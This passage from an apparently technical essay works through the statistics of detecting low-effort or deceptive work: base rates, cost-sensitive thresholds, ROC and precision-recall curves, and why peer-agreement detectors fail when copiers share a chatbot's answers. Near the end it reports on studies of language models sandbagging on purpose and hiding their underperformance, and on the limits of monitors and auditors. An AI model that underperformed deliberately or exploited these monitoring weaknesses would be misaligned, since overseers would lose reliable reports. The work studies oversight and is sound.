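If the internal set had been balanced, a precision of 81% would imply a false positive rate of about 20%. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged around a fifth of the honest responses in real use, but it flagged only 2.1% of all responses. So either the set was mostly honest conversations, or its honest conversations were much harder to judge than ordinary ones. The precision in real use could be close to 81% or far from it, because the same 2.1% flag rate is consistent with both. If the monitor still caught 84% of deceptive responses, its precision was 80% if 2% of responses were deceptive, and 40% if 1% were.

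The same arithmetic applies to people who look for problems by hand. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) told their auditors to expect a prevalence of 50%. They calculate that at a prevalence of 1%, only about 1.6% of the auditors' flags would be correct.

Some researchers now build a stated prevalence into their measures. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models, reports "Precision@π", which is calculated by Bayes' rule from the tested true and false positive rates and a prevalence, π, chosen to match the intended use. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, propose a similar measure for defenses against faked video and voice calls. A developer can still make a detector look better than it is by reporting precision only at a high π, but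 a buyer who has the true and false positive rates can redo the calculation for her own setting.

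## Setting the threshold when low effort is rare or common

Developers often choose the detector threshold that gives the highest accuracy on a balanced test. That threshold suits a population in which half the work is low-effort, provided false positives and false negatives are equally bad, but it can be badly wrong under other conditions.

Suppose the scores of genuine and low-effort responses follow two normal distributions of equal spread, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.75. On a balanced test, the most accurate threshold lies midway between the two peaks. At that threshold, the detector flags 68.3% of low-effort responses and 31.7% of genuine ones, so it misclassifies 3,167 of every 10,000 responses, whatever share of them is low-effort. An overseer would make fewer errors by flagging nothing when 1% of responses are low-effort (100 errors per 10,000) or by flagging everything when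 90% are (1,000 errors per 10,000).

### Weighing a false accusation against a miss

A better threshold takes into account what each error costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives it by comparing expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that a particular response is low-effort, given its score. Let C_FP be the cost of a false accusation, meaning how much worse it is to flag a genuine response than to leave it alone. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to pass a low-effort response than to flag it. A flag has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and no flag has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

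*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false accusation and a miss are equally bad, the overseer should flag a response when the probability that it is low-effort exceeds 50%. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, the cutoff rises to 90%. If a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false accusation, the cutoff falls to 5%, so the overseer should flag even some responses that are very probably genuine.

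The cutoff can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, a bank that approves a purchase earns 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. Refusing the purchase gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and costs the bank $20 if it is legitimate, because the customer is annoyed. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds about 4%. An overseer could likewise use a lower cutoff for a safety report than for a routine summary.

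The cutoff for *p* does not depend on prevalence, but *p* itself does. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response is low-effort are the prior odds multiplied by *L*, the likelihood ratio of its score. This *L* is how many times more common that exact score is among low-effort responses than among genuine ones. (The ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate is different, because it describes all flagged responses together, including those far above the threshold.) Putting these odds into the cost rule gives

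*L* > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

where π is prevalence. As low effort becomes rarer, the right side grows and each flag needs stronger evidence. For the detector with an AUC of 0.75 and equally bad errors, the rule gives:

| Prevalence | Required *L* | Low-effort responses flagged | Genuine responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.0007% | 0.000006% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.4% | 0.27% |
| 50% | 1 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
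| 90% | 0.11 | 99.7% | 96.6% |

At 1% prevalence, the best threshold catches about seven of every million low-effort responses, so the overseer might as well switch the detector off. Its scores are almost never strong enough evidence to outweigh prior odds of 1 to 99. At 90% prevalence, the best policy is to flag nearly everything.

The same rule can be drawn on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The slope of the curve at any threshold equals *L* there. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* uses straight lines that join points of equal expected cost, and the best threshold is where the highest such line touches the curve. To choose among several detectors, an overseer draws all their curves on one plot and stretches a boundary around the outside. A detector whose curve never touches that boundary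 isn't the best choice at any prevalence or any ratio of costs.

### The false positive rate that a target precision requires

Sometimes an overseer can't put a cost on each error but knows how often she wants her flags to be right. Solving the odds form of Bayes' rule for the false positive rate gives the most she can tolerate for a target precision *q*:

FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π) × (1 − *q*) / *q*

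For 90% precision at 1% prevalence, with a true positive rate of 70%, this is 0.7 × 1/99 × 1/9, or about 0.08%. The detector may flag roughly one genuine response in 1,300. With the same true positive rate, other targets require:

| Prevalence | For 50% precision | For 90% precision | For 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.008% | 0.0007% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.08% | 0.007% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.08% |
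| 50% | 70% | 7.8% | 0.7% |

When low effort is rare, a tenfold drop in prevalence cuts the tolerable false-positive rate about tenfold. The rates in the table are also optimistic, because a threshold strict enough to reach them will usually catch less than 70% of low-effort work, which lowers the tolerable rate further.

A simulation by Huang and colleagues shows that when the signal is strong, a low false positive rate can make most flags correct even if real cases are rare. They ran two versions of their price-jump detector on artificial data in which 2% of the candidates were real jumps. The version with the faulty threshold described earlier had a false positive rate of 36.1% and a precision of 5.3%. The version with a correctly scaled threshold had a false positive rate of 0.27% and a precision of 88.2%. Those figures imply that each caught about 99% of the real jumps, so the stricter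 threshold lost almost no detections. Detectors of low effort rarely have such a clean signal. One exception is a signal that the overseer plants, such as the watermark that the machine-learning conference ICML hid in papers under review.

### What a typical AUC buys

An AUC of 0.75 is near the top of the 0.64 to 0.77 range that Robertson and Koyejo give for item-level detection, and far above their result for peer review. If genuine and low-effort scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUC determines the whole ROC curve. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is *d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.75 gives *d* = 0.954. A false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.326 standard deviations above the genuine peak, which is 1.372 above the low-effort peak. 8.5% of low-effort responses score that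 high. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 outputs would yield 8 or 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, for a precision of about 8%.

The same calculation for other detectors gives:

| AUC | Caught at 1% FPR | Precision at 1% prevalence | Caught at 0.1% FPR | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3.7% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 8.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 0.85 | 19% | 16% | 5.2% | 34% |
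| 0.95 | 50% | 34% | 22% | 69% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 46% | 58% | 85% |

If 1% of responses are low-effort, a detector would need an AUC of about 0.995 to catch 70% of them with 90% precision. At that prevalence, a detector with an AUC of 0.75 could reach 90% precision only at a threshold that catches fewer than one in a billion low-effort responses.

These figures come from a model, and real scores may behave differently at strict thresholds. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two detectors that both have an AUC of 0.8. The first spreads positives evenly over the range of scores and gives most negatives low scores. The second gives most positives high scores but spreads negatives evenly, so many negatives score just as high. The distributions they used imply that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the first detector catches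 31.6% of positives and the second 3.9%. At 1% prevalence, their precision would be 24% and 4%. The normal model predicts 11% precision for a detector with the same AUC, so it could be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

An overseer who wants to use a strict threshold therefore has to measure the false positive rate at that threshold, which takes many responses that she knows are genuine. If the detector flags none of *n* genuine responses, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. She needs 300 genuine responses with no flags to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,800 to show that it is below 0.08%. Even a detector with a true rate of 0.02% would flag at least one of those 3,800 about half the time, and so fail the test. Estimating the rate takes far more responses than bounding it. To estimate a rate of 0.08% to within a quarter of its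 value, she needs about 60 false flags, and so nearly 80,000 genuine responses. A rate of 1% takes about 6,000.

The sample must be separate from the one used to choose the threshold, because a threshold chosen to avoid the false flags in one sample will produce more false flags in the next. The calculation also assumes independent errors, so 38 responses from each of 100 workers contain less information than 3,800 responses from different people.

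### When flags are worth having

Whether low precision matters depends on what the overseer would do without the detector. She could check nothing, check everything, or check a random sample. Lift, which is precision divided by prevalence, measures how many times as many low-effort outputs she finds per check by following flags as by checking at random. In the running example at 1% prevalence, the 1,060 flagged outputs include 70 low-effort ones, while a random 1,060 would include 10.6 on average, so the lift is 6.6.

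Lift can't exceed 1/π, because precision can't exceed 100%. At 90% prevalence, a perfect detector has a lift of only 1.11, and the example detector has a lift of 1.09. Of the 6,400 outputs it flags, 6,300 are low-effort, but a random sample of 6,400 would contain about 5,760.

Lift ignores what a check costs and what it gains. Net benefit includes both. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it with a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's cutoff is a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The formula is

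net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × *w*

where *w* is the odds at the cutoff, which equals C_FP / C_FN. The result is in units of correct detections per case. In their hypothetical example, 10% of the men have the dangerous cancer, and a test catches 40% of those cancers with a false positive rate of 10%. The net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, as if the doctor had found three cancers per hundred men with no unnecessary biopsies. Doing a biopsy on everyone, or on no one, has a net benefit of zero. Only 31% of the positive tests are correct, yet the test is well worth using.

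For a company that re-checks work, suppose a check costs $2 and finding a low-effort output is worth $40. Checking pays when the probability of low effort exceeds 2/40, or 5%. With the example detector at 1% prevalence, its options for 10,000 outputs are:

| Policy | Checks | Low-effort outputs found | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Check everything | 10,000 | 100 | −$16,000 |
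| Check 1,060 at random | 1,060 | about 11 | about −$1,700 |
| Check the 1,060 flagged | 1,060 | 70 | +$680 |

Flags make checking worthwhile here even though 93% of them are wrong. A genuine worker loses little or nothing when her output is re-checked, and the result shows that her work was genuine.

The same flags would do more harm than good if the company docked pay or banned workers based on a flag alone. Suppose it considers a wrongful penalty nine times as bad as a missed shirker, which makes the cutoff 90%. The net benefit per 10,000 outputs is then 70 − 9 × 990, or −8,840. That is as bad as missing 8,840 low-effort outputs, when only 100 exist, so the company would do better to ignore the flags. Ho and colleagues make the same distinction for defenses against faked calls, where more false alarms can be justified for a callback before a large transfer than for blocking routine calls.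 They add that running checks only at high-value decisions can raise precision if attacks are more common there.

The formula also shows when flags beat both checking everything and checking nothing. Acting on flags is better than doing nothing if precision is above the cutoff. It is better than acting on everything if the low-effort share of the unflagged outputs is below the cutoff. The running example gives these ranges:

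| Prevalence | Lift | Highest possible lift | Cutoffs at which flags are the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 100 | 0.3% to 6.6% |
| 10% | 4.4 | 10 | 3.6% to 44% |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2 | 25% to 87.5% |
| 90% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 75% to 98.4% |

Cutoffs for further checking tend to be low. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, for instance, considers cutoffs from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert. With cutoffs in this range, the example detector is useful at 10% prevalence. At 90% prevalence, it can't help choose what to check, because 75% of the unflagged outputs are low-effort and they should all be checked too.

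At 90% prevalence, a cutoff of 90% falls within the range, so judged by net benefit, the company could penalize workers on flags alone. But net benefit adds up harms without regard to who suffers them, and a wrongly penalized worker gains nothing from the many correct flags on other people's work.

### Correcting a detector's probabilities for a new prevalence

Many detectors report a probability instead of a bare score. If developers trained the detector on a balanced sample, its "90% likely to be low-effort" holds only where half of all responses are low-effort. Elkan proves a formula for converting such a probability to a new prevalence, and in terms of odds it is a single multiplication:

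new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

In a balanced training sample, the prior odds of low effort are 1, so a reported probability of 90% corresponds to odds of 9. At 1% prevalence, the prior odds are 1/99, which reduces those odds to 9/99, or a probability of 8.3%. A reported 99% becomes 50%. An overseer who wants to act only on responses that are at least 90% likely to be low-effort therefore needs a threshold of 99.9% at this prevalence. At 90% prevalence, a reported 10% corresponds to a probability of 50%.

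The correction doesn't change the order of the responses, so it can't improve the AUC or separate responses that the detector confuses. It also rests on two assumptions. One (label shift, or prior probability shift) is that only the proportion of low-effort responses has changed, and that scores within each class are distributed as they were in the test. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider this reasonable in medicine when a disease causes the features that a test measures and only the disease's frequency differs between populations.

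The other assumption is that the probabilities were calibrated before the correction, meaning that about 90% of the test responses reported as 90% likely to be low-effort really were. A good AUC doesn't guarantee this. Vickers and colleagues note that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, though a patient with a 40% risk would then hear that it was 4%. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and he recommends finding the right threshold for them by experiment. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example of a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on its original population but still needs the correction on a new one with a different mix.

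Flores and colleagues observe that a detector needs good calibration only around the threshold. If prevalence is uncertain, the detector needs good calibration across the range of thresholds that the possible prevalences imply. Suppose an overseer with a cutoff of 50% thinks that prevalence lies between 0.5% and 5%. If the detector was trained on balanced data, its reported probabilities have to be accurate from 95% to 99.5%. Calibration is also hardest to check in this range, because few genuine test responses get scores that high.

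Developers sometimes change the mix of training examples so that the detector accounts for how serious each kind of error is. Elkan gives a formula for how much to change it. For example, to make a learner act at a probability of 90% instead of its usual 50%, developers would multiply the number of genuine examples by nine. But he argues that changing the mix has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners learn. He recommends training on the data as they are, then using the estimated probabilities to set the threshold.

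### ROC curves or precision-recall curves

Researchers disagree about how to display a detector's performance when the class it looks for is rare. The main alternative to the ROC curve is the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the true positive rate (also called recall). The area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A detector that guesses at random has an area equal to the prevalence, whereas its area under the ROC curve is 0.5 at any prevalence.

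Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for precision-recall curves because they show what fraction of positive verdicts are correct. In one of their examples, a tenfold increase in negatives cuts precision from about 75% to about 25% but leaves the ROC curve unchanged. They also re-tested programs that search a worm's genome for the genes of microRNAs, small regulatory molecules. Only 111 of the 13,555 candidates were real. RNAmicro had the highest area under the ROC curve (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder had about twice the area under the precision-recall curve (0.106 against 0.054). Someone who could test only the top candidates in a laboratory would probably have done better with MiRFinder.

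In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply that the ROC curve stays valid when prevalence changes, and that anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from a point on the curve. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on both how well the detector separates the classes and the prevalence in the data set. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the prevalence from this area, dividing the area by the prevalence and rescaling it, but none of these removed the dependence on prevalence, because its form differs from one detector to another. For users who care only about performance at low false positive rates, they recommend the area under just the part of the ROC curve with rates up to, say, 10%. This partial area doesn't change with prevalence, and it separates Saito and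 Rehmsmeier's two simulated detectors, which the full AUC doesn't distinguish.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show exactly how the two areas differ. If the threshold is set at the score of each positive case in turn, then

area under the ROC curve = 1 − average of FPR

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / flag rate)

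Dividing by the flag rate gives more weight to false positives at strict thresholds, where there are few flags. Fixing a mistake among the highest scores therefore raises the precision-recall area most, while fixing any mistake raises the ROC area by the same amount. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the class is. They found 424 papers that call the precision-recall area better for rare classes. Of these, 167 cite no source for the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it.

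By McDermott and colleagues' reasoning, an overseer who penalizes people based on flags should care most about mistakes at the top of the ranking, which is a reason to use the area under the precision-recall curve. But they also prove that this measure can favor groups with higher prevalence. In a simulation with two groups, at 5% and 1% prevalence, they repeatedly made whichever change to the model most raised the precision-recall area. The model improved mainly for the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it got worse for the 1% group. On four real data sets, where the groups differed less, the effect was mild and appeared mainly where the gap in prevalence was larger. A developer who tuned a detector this way might give honest workers in a mostly honest group less accurate verdicts. Measuring the strict end of the ROC curve separately for each group avoids this.

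The two sides agree on the mathematics, and Saito and Rehmsmeier's case for precision-recall curves assumes test data with roughly the same class mix as the intended population. Tests of low-effort detectors usually use a different mix, and a precision-recall curve from a balanced test shows precision only at 50% prevalence. *Resolving power* (2023) warns that even with a realistic mix, the curve is imprecise when the sample is small and the classes are very unequal. A developer with a balanced test can avoid both problems by measuring the strict end of the ROC curve on many genuine responses, then calculating precision from it for each prevalence users might face.

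## When the detector's own error rates change in deployment

Using Bayes' rule to estimate a detector's precision in a new setting from test results requires its true and false positive rates to stay the same when prevalence changes. Introductory texts often take this for granted. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable" and mentions only in a parenthesis that they can vary with study design and population. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* is more explicit, saying that the rates carry over if the reference standard is the same and the settings and populations are similar.

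Detectors of low effort often have different error rates in deployment than in testing. A peer-based detector's error rates depend on how many of the other workers are shirking and in what way. With any detector, the shirkers and genuine workers in deployment may also differ from those in the test.

### How copying can reverse the ranking

The simplest peer-based score is the share of tasks on which a worker gives the same answer as a randomly chosen peer. The detector flags workers whose score is low. The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Two genuine workers agree on 70% of tasks. A genuine worker and a shirker agree on 50%. Two shirkers agree on 90%, because they copy their answers from the same chatbot. If *q* is the share of shirkers in a large crowd, the average scores are

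genuine worker: 0.7 × (1 − *q*) + 0.5 × *q* = 0.7 − 0.2*q*

shirker: 0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 0.9 × *q* = 0.5 + 0.4*q*

When shirkers are very rare, genuine workers score 0.2 higher than shirkers. The gap is 0.2 − 0.6*q*, so it closes at *q* = 1/3. Above that, genuine workers score lower than shirkers, even though neither group's way of working nor the detector has changed.

To see what this does to the error rates, suppose the score averages 50 comparisons, each on a different task with a random peer. Its standard deviation is then about 0.07. The overseer flags everyone below 0.60, halfway between the two averages when shirkers are very rare. The last column of the table gives the precision she would predict if she measured the error rates at 1% shirkers and assumed that they stayed fixed:

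| Shirkers | Average score, genuine | Average score, shirkers | Shirkers flagged | Genuine flagged | Precision | Predicted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 91% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 80% | 13% | 41% | 56% |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.58 | 61% | 20% | 44% | 74% |
| 33% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 32% | 32% | 33% | 85% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 8% | 50% | 13% | 92% |

With fixed error rates, precision always rises with prevalence. Here, as prevalence increases, precision rises to a little over 40% and then falls. When half the crowd shirks, a flag makes it more likely that the worker was genuine, so an overseer who banned everyone flagged would raise the share of shirkers among the remaining workers from 50% to 65%.

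The crossing point depends on all three agreement rates. If *a* is the rate between genuine workers, *b* the rate between a genuine worker and a shirker, and *c* the rate between shirkers, and if *a* is greater than *b*, the scores cross at

*q* = (*a* − *b*) / [(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *b*)]

If shirkers agree with each other no more than they agree with genuine workers, as when they answer at random, the ranking never reverses. If shirkers agree with each other as much as genuine workers do, it reverses when shirkers make up half the workers. If they agree with each other more than genuine workers do, they can rank above genuine workers while still a minority.

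More refined scores don't necessarily avoid the problem. The correlated agreement mechanism, a standard method in peer prediction, takes how often a worker agrees with her peers on the same task and subtracts how often her answers agree with theirs on different tasks. This stops people from scoring well by always giving the most common answer. If 5% of comments are toxic, someone who always answers "not toxic" agrees with her peers on most comments, but her answers agree just as often with theirs on other comments, so she gains nothing. But two people who copy from the same chatbot gain, because their answers vary from task to task and match on the same task.

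The theorems behind peer prediction don't rule this out either. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by deviating while everyone else is honest. The proof assumes either that everyone has the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another, or that the pool of participants and experts is large and their beliefs come from one distribution. It does not cover how an honest minority ranks among a majority of copiers, and copying can be an equilibrium too.

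The same paper gives an intuitive reason for optimism. A person who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who gets it wrong usually can't guess what the solver will answer. This argument depends on shirkers having only part of the information that a careful worker has, so it fails when they share something she has never seen, such as guesses from the same chatbot.

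### A test with simulated cheaters

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, measured this effect on real crowd work. One dataset holds 3,459 social media comments on political news, which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled as hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers judged each comment, and each worker judged 73 comments on average. The other holds 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Workers from the platform Prolific rated which answer in each pair was better on a scale from 0 to 4, with two ordinary raters and two experts per pair.

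No one knows which of these workers shirked, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as genuine and replaced a random share with three kinds of simulated cheaters. The first kind submitted a language model's labels for every question, the second drew labels at random in the proportions found in the data, and the third gave the most common label on 90% of questions and a random one on the rest. The researchers varied the share of model copiers from 0 to 20% and ran 50 trials at each value, drawing the shares of the other two kinds at random between 0 and 20%.

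They compared several scores. Simple agreement works as in the illustration above. Correlated agreement adds the subtraction. Expectation-maximization, or EM, alternates between estimating the right answers from the workers' reliability and estimating their reliability from those answers. The fourth score, conditioned agreement, is the researchers' own. With GPT-4 as the cheaters' model, the AUCs were as follows, with the lowest-decile value in brackets (a tenth of the trials fell below it):

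| Labels | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | EM | Conditioned agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |

Correlated agreement and EM did well when few workers copied from a model, but their AUCs fell markedly as the share of copiers grew. On the preference ratings, the average AUC was around 0.7, but in some trials all three older methods ranked genuine workers as more suspicious than cheaters. An overseer who doesn't know how many of her workers are copying can't tell whether her case is average or one where the ranking is reversed.

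The falling AUC has two causes that the experiment doesn't separate. As copiers become more common, they change the peers against whom everyone is scored. They also make up a larger share of the cheaters the method has to find, and they are harder to find than people who answer at random. In the preference data, a score based on shared information could rank a copier above an expert even if no one else copied, because GPT-4's ratings shared more information with the human ratings than two experts' ratings shared with each other.

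### Subtracting what the chatbot knows

In the repair that Zhang and colleagues propose, the requester (the person who posted the tasks) runs a language model on the questions and groups them by the label the model gives. To score a worker, the method picks a question that the worker and a peer both answered, and adds a point if their answers agree. It then picks another question that the peer answered and that has the same model label, and subtracts a point if the peer's answer to it agrees with the worker's answer to the first question. Two answers count as agreeing if, among questions with that model label, they occur together more often than they would by chance.

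Suppose the requester's model labels 30 comments as toxic, and a copier submits "toxic" for all 30. Whatever her peers answered, she matches them as often on different comments as on the same comment, so her points cancel out. Two people who read the comments may both decide that certain ones are merely rude. They then match more often on the same comment than on different ones, so they still have points after the subtraction. In expectation, the score measures the information that two workers share beyond the model's label.

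How much cheating the method can resist depends on what the requester's labels capture. Under the stronger of two sets of assumptions, once the requester's labels are known, a cheater's labels give almost no further information about the truth or about other cheaters' labels. No strategy then beats honest work by more than a small margin, even if workers do the task and then blend their own answer with the chatbot's. The data contradict these assumptions, because separate runs of one model were still correlated after the researchers controlled for a third run.

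A weaker assumption is enough against simple shirkers, who on each task either work honestly or submit something copied or random. The assumption is that two genuine workers share more information, beyond what is in the requester's labels, than two copiers do or than a copier and a genuine worker do. This held in almost every case when the requester used the same model as the cheaters. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference ratings, where two copiers still shared slightly more than two human raters (0.256 against 0.225). The method still had an AUC of 0.85 there, but copiers made up no more than 20% of the crowd. By the crossing-point arithmetic, copiers who share more with each other than genuine workers do could reverse the ranking before they make up half the crowd.

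The method also needs the right model. A requester who doesn't know which one the cheaters use can compute the score separately for several candidates and keep each worker's lowest score. A genuine worker should do well whichever model the requester subtracts, while a copier should do badly on at least one. This approach gave the most consistent results when cheaters chose between two models. Running the model on half the questions was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one combination of labels and model.

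In some crowds the older methods work better. When cheaters used GPT-3.5 on the preference ratings, EM scored 0.96 and conditioned agreement 0.91. Copiers also stand out as ordinary outliers when they are few or each use a different model. A cruder fix, which counts only agreements that differ from the requester's model, did worse than guessing (0.47) when cheaters used GPT-3.5 to label toxicity. Conditioned agreement's main advantage is therefore that it rarely fails badly, which matters most to an overseer who knows little about her crowd.

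Zhang and colleagues restrict their claims to tasks where human judgment is the standard. If models become much better than people at a task, what people's answers share beyond a model's answer may be mistakes, which the method would reward. They used five models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models, all well behind current ones. For free text such as peer reviews, they outline a heuristic version that their theorems don't cover. In this version, a language model rates each review on 19 aspects, and the method removes the part of the ratings that aligns with the requester's own machine-written review.

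### Scoring a model against its own reruns

If the worker is an AI model, an overseer can run it again instead of using peers. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, describes two ways to reward the model using only these repeated runs. In the simpler one, the overseer runs the model twice on the same task. If the answers don't match, the model loses a point. If they match, she runs it on fresh random tasks until an answer matches the original one, and gives it points equal to the number of fresh tasks minus one.

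A model that gives the same answer to every task matches on the first fresh task and earns nothing. A model that gives each of 100 equally common tasks its own consistent answer needs an average of 100 fresh tasks to get a match, and earns an average of 99. Robertson proves that the average payment equals a standard measure of how much information the answers retain about the task. This payment does not depend on how common shirking is among other workers.

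The number of reruns has no upper limit, and people can't be rerun because they remember their first answer. A more serious problem for detecting shirking is that the payment rewards answers that distinguish one task from another, however little work went into them. A model that read only headlines would earn the full payment if it summarized each headline consistently and no two were alike. Robertson and Koyejo's critic had a similar weakness in peer review.

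### Instructed shirkers and real ones

Experimenters usually instruct people to shirk, and those people may do so more obviously than people who hope to get away with it. Medical tests have a similar problem. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* compares samples in a model of cholesterol tests. At the same prevalence, near 50%, a sample of very sick and very healthy people can give an accuracy close to 100%, while a sample with values closer to the cutoff gives much weaker results. Two balanced tests of the same detector can therefore produce very different error rates.

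Survey research offers a direct comparison between simulated and human carelessness. Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021), in *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to people online. They told some to consider each statement carefully and others to finish quickly without reading properly. After exclusions, 361 careful and 244 careless respondents remained. The researchers also simulated careless respondents who answered at random, stayed near the middle of the scale or repeated a pattern such as 1-2-3-1-2-3. For each kind of data they trained a classifier that combines many small decision trees, then tested it on 180 respondents, of whom 18 were careless. These are averages over 1,000 repetitions:

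| Careless respondents | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random | 74% | 1% | 90% |
| Simulated, near the middle | 88% | 1% | 90% |
| Simulated, repeating pattern | 93% | 4% | 74% |
| Human, told to be careless | 60% | 29% | 19% |

Prevalence was 10% in every row, so the drop in precision comes entirely from the change in error rates. The classifier for human respondents also had the advantage of using response times. The performance of an older statistic, which measures how far a person's answers lie from the average pattern, fell even further. It caught nearly all the simulated random respondents with 97% precision, but only 18% of the careless humans with 13% precision.

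Schroeders and colleagues suggest that real carelessness is more erratic than the patterns people simulate. They also suspect that some respondents ignored their instructions. If some of the "careful" group were careless, some apparent false positives were correct, and the true precision was higher than 19%. Such mislabeling is unlikely to account for the whole gap, since the researchers included only respondents who confirmed that they had followed their instructions.

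Even these human respondents were careless because researchers told them to be. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) varied how much of a questionnaire people answered carelessly. In one of their experiments, online workers filled in a questionnaire twice, carefully the first time. The second time, the researchers told one group to answer everything without effort and another to do so only for the last third. They promised that nobody would lose pay. The questionnaire included eight bogus items, like "I have never used a computer".

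With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, the bogus items caught 85% of the fully careless responses but only 17% of the partly careless ones. The AUC fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.89. At 10% prevalence, these rates give a precision of 90% for full carelessness and 65% for partial carelessness, falling to 46% and 15% at 1% prevalence. Workers who want to avoid a penalty have good reason to be careless on only part of a job, so the figures for partial carelessness are probably closer to what an overseer would see.

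A further difficulty with instructed shirking is that AI models may not follow the instruction. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small models a hard multiple-choice test with ten options per question, once normally and once with instructions to underperform. Cacioli was looking for scores below the 10% expected from guessing. Clinicians treat such scores as strong evidence of faking, because a person has to know the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

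None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below chance. Two models mostly did not follow the instruction and repeated about 60% to 90% of their normal answers. The third, Llama-3-8B, shifted its answers toward the middle letters, choosing E or F on 58% of questions. Its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was E.

These failures distort a detector's measured error rates in opposite directions. An experimenter who labels every instructed response as low-effort will count responses that ignored the instruction as misses, which makes the detector look worse than it is. A detector that looks for favorite answer positions would catch Llama easily, but might miss a model that avoids right answers without leaving a pattern. Two of the models could do something close to that. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer, their accuracy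 fell as low as 2.4%.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compares instructed with trained behavior for a related problem, lying. The researchers tested lie detectors on 31 open models instructed to lie and 13 models they had trained to hide something. Some of the trained models underperformed at mathematics in English and denied it. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so guessing gives 0.5.

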